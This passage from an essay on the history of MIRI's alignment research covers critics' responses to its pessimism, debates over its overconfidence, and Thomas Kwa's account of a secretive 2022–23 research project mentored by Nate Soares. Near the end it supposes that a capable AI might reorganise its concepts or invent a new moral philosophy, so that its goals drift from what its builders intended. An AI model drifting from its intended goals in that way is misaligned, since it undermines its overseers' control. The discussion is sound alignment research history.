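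People with inside knowledge may also hesitate to criticise. Kosoy wrote that she had mostly not felt comfortable criticising MIRI while it was paying her. She said MIRI had never pressed her to keep quiet, but that criticising it still felt unnerving.

### Adam Shimi's charge

In the same September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky called most alignment research "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, was furious. He wrote that some of the field's first and brightest thinkers had pursued whatever puzzles fascinated them, and that "when they realized they were not actually making progress" they had dismissed everyone else's work instead of changing direction.

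Shimi's arguments were better than his tone suggested. He thought MIRI had a record of choosing research with only a very indirect bearing on alignment, so others should not simply trust its judgement of their work. Every researcher he knew outside Yudkowsky's immediate circle, including Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI, thought it possible, though perhaps very hard, to align AI built with existing methods. Shimi agreed that current proposals had problems, and expected that he already knew some of the ones Yudkowsky would point out. But he did not see how those problems could show that everyone was doomed, since it is extremely hard to prove that no one will ever solve a problem.

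Bensinger replied that MIRI did value some other people's work. It employed Hubinger and helped fund research by Stuart Armstrong, whom Yudkowsky had praised in the chat. Yudkowsky had also liked a post by John Wentworth enough to ask that MIRI's newsletter mention it. Wentworth argued that Yudkowsky had given his grounds for pessimism in essays many years earlier, which much of the field had not read. If so, Yudkowsky did not invent those grounds to excuse a failure in 2020.

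A remark by Yudkowsky may support this. According to a commenter on *What just happened*, he said in an interview that "I did my crying in 2015", which the commenter took to mean that he had lost hope then, two years before the programme began. Others at MIRI stayed hopeful for longer. Soares wrote in 2018 that clearing up enough confusion in time had always seemed to MIRI "difficult, but possible".

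Another participant in the 2021 discussion noticed that everyone's views seemed to flatter their own efforts. This was true of Yudkowsky, but also of people who thought alignment would be easy and had built careers on methods that would work only if they were right. The participant trusted people more when they could drop a line of research that had not worked out. Shimi answered that MIRI seemed to change its mind only under tremendous pressure, but that knowing more about its internal debates could completely change his view.

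Shimi later apologised for being aggressive and uncharitable. He had taken "fake" to mean that researchers were knowingly pretending, but now thought Yudkowsky had meant something closer to doing one's best without really expecting to succeed. He said his attack on MIRI's own research had been beside the point, and he regretted making it more unpleasant for MIRI to share its views. He did not retract the underlying issues he had raised, but said other people had discussed them better.

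Shimi's guess about motives has little support, given how old Yudkowsky's arguments were. His point about the burden of proof is much stronger. MIRI's lack of progress is a reason to doubt its approach, and perhaps its judgement, but anyone who wants to dismiss another approach has to find a flaw in it.

### Kosoy and Dai on the lesson people drew

When MIRI "essentially declared defeat", Kosoy wrote, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. She thought this was the wrong lesson, and she saw it as a loss because she believes any serious attempt at alignment needs a mathematical theory of agents. She also thought MIRI's extreme pessimism discouraged people. Some reasoned that if MIRI was right they were doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it was wrong.

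MIRI had tried to prevent this misunderstanding. Bensinger's *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* had warned readers not to take MIRI's pessimism as advice to give up on alignment. MIRI also continued its agent foundations research after 2020.

Readers who dismissed all mathematical theory therefore concluded more than MIRI had said. But the research was private, so they had only MIRI's statements to judge it by. The difference between their conclusion and MIRI's became harder to see in 2024, when MIRI reported that Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity should not yet be attempting technical alignment.

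Dai thought MIRI had made two opposite mistakes. In 2011 he was already arguing for making humans smarter first and leaving alignment to those smarter humans. He recalled that MIRI disagreed mainly because it was too confident of solving the problem quickly. By 2024 Yudkowsky and Soares agreed with his plan, but Dai thought MIRI was now probably too confident that alignment was hard. He put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 50%, which he considered more than enough to justify a pause in AI development. He feared that mistakes by MIRI in a large public campaign would discredit everyone else who wanted a pause.

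The evidence of early overconfidence is mixed. In a video that was online by 2011, Yudkowsky described his job as designing a friendly AI, one that would be good for humanity, and then building it himself. But in an early paper he wrote that he was not strongly confident that friendly AI was easier or safer than improving human intelligence, and that he might switch jobs if he found a better way. By 2017 MIRI thought its new research would probably fail.

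In the discussion of his retrospective, Ngo defended the old plan on other grounds, arguing that it "failed gracefully". MIRI's first step was to understand how agents work, so getting stuck there would do little damage. A group that starts by spending large sums on systems it does not understand can do a great deal of damage.

This is a fair defence of MIRI's choice of research, but it doesn't answer Dai's worry about confidence. If MIRI misjudged the difficulty of the problem when it was hopeful, it should be less sure of its judgement now.

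### Thomas Kwa's year with Soares

Outsiders know more about a smaller MIRI project that began in September 2022, almost two years after the December update. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is an online dialogue about it that several of Kwa's teammates joined. The project arose independently when Vivek Hebbar, who had been trying to think concretely about the sharp left turn, asked Soares to mentor him and some friends.

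Hebbar, Kwa and Peter Barnett started the project, and three others joined in 2023. They talked to Soares for about four hours a day one week in six, and worked without him the rest of the time. They first tried to describe the sharp left turn, then shifted towards studying the basic principles of how an ideal mind would choose actions based on their consequences. They usually worked on a problem for a few days to a few months, found it intractable or not quite what they wanted, and dropped it.

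Soares was also trying to teach them his method of deconfusion, in which a researcher looks for two intuitions that conflict, then works through examples and tries to prove theorems until the conflict disappears. For practice, the team considered a driver who passes a cliff and does not swerve off it. The driver feels that they could have swerved, but in a deterministic universe they could not have. Kwa thought this was only a confusion about the word "could". He became better at analysing a conflict once he had one, but never learned how Soares found promising ones.

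Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, described a more productive example. He wanted a simple model of an agent that learns more about the world without changing what its goal means. He represented the agent's beliefs as a network of linked variables, so that the agent could replace one part with a more detailed version without changing the goal. Barnett noticed that this agent could not plan to gather evidence. To fix that, the team had to let the agent predict its own future planning, which led them to a problem that had motivated logical induction. They had learned why the older research mattered, but Gillen did not think they had found anything that other people didn't already know.

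Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by the results. He blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. Most of the team had at most a year and a half of research experience. Soares looked distressed when he thought they had misunderstood something, so they became less willing to disagree with him. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said this would be harder for him.

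Secrecy caused trouble here too. Soares did not tell the team most of his detailed ideas because he thought these were close to insights that could make AI more capable. He thought the team's chance of success was too small to justify that risk. The team also needed his permission to pass on what he did tell them. Because they were trying to absorb his way of thinking, they had trouble telling which ideas were his, so they shared very little.

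When they finally talked to Buck Shlegeris, MIRI's former recruiter, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. The most important was that their ideas were too similar to other computer scientists' to leave many easy discoveries. This is the clearest known case of the harm Soares accepted in 2018 when he chose to get less outside feedback. It doesn't show that the same thing happened in the 2017 programme, whose researchers were more experienced and could probably talk to one another more freely.

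Kwa's teammates disagreed about how badly the year had gone. According to Bird Concept and colleagues, Gillen learned more in those months than at any other time in his life, and found the secrecy rules basically reasonable. He agreed that the project had failed "by the standard of actually solving any part of alignment", and thought poor communication had roughly halved its speed. Barnett thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares did not consider promising, and had understood what Soares wanted only around June 2023, when it was too late. Hebbar was still somewhat excited about a direction he had started that month.

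Soares read little of the dialogue but replied that it lacked context. He said he had been happy to give Hebbar money but reluctant to give much of his own attention, so the two had settled on occasional meetings, a compromise neither liked. He added that his own hopes had not driven the project. When Kwa asked whether he could learn the skills by studying a small language model, Soares did not see how. He said that if he had known a way to solve alignment with such experiments, he would have been doing them himself.

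The team said the project had inexperienced researchers, a part-time mentor and about a year to work. It had little chance of succeeding even if alignment is fairly easy, so its failure is very weak evidence that alignment is hard.

The reasons Kwa gave are more useful than the bare result, because other researchers can examine them and look for ways round the problems. He thought many proposals had failed because a capable AI will probably reflect on its own thinking. It might reorganise all its concepts, so that a goal no longer means what its builders intended, or invent a new moral philosophy and change its priorities.

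The team members also drew different lessons. Kwa moved towards experiments on existing AI, where he expected to find out sooner whether he was making progress. He pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out by pure reasoning that living things must store hereditary information digitally, but that it took X-ray images to reveal the structure of DNA. Kwa later noted that a reader had added important context to this example. Gillen wanted to continue with the most confusing problems because so few people worked on them. People who spent months on the same project disagreed about what to do next, so an outsider should be cautious about drawing a general lesson from a programme that MIRI has described only in outline.

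### What former and present staff say

Shlegeris had worked on MIRI's private research. On a podcast from Redwood Research, the laboratory he later helped start, he recalled that by about 2021 MIRI had "kind of given up on" the big project he had been part of. He mentioned this in passing, to explain how little organised alignment research there was at the time, and did not say why the project had failed.

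The MIRI employee who wrote in 2025 that a research push had achieved almost nothing also called the push "an ambitious, many-person project for a speculative idea". That sounds like the 2017 programme, although the dates the employee gave don't match it well.

A reader had asked what MIRI's past projects showed about its ability to carry out new ones. The employee found it hard to generalise, because different people had led different projects and few of them remained. The employee offered two fairly ordinary lessons, that projects had a chance only if someone with a clear and ambitious vision was in charge, and that small, well-defined projects succeeded more often than large, vague ones.

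The employee also thought that people at MIRI were usually about right when they estimated a project's chance of success. MIRI has not published a list of those forecasts, so no one else can check this. If they were about right on the 2017 programme, which MIRI had expected to fail, the employee could call such a programme both the right bet and a complete loss without contradiction.
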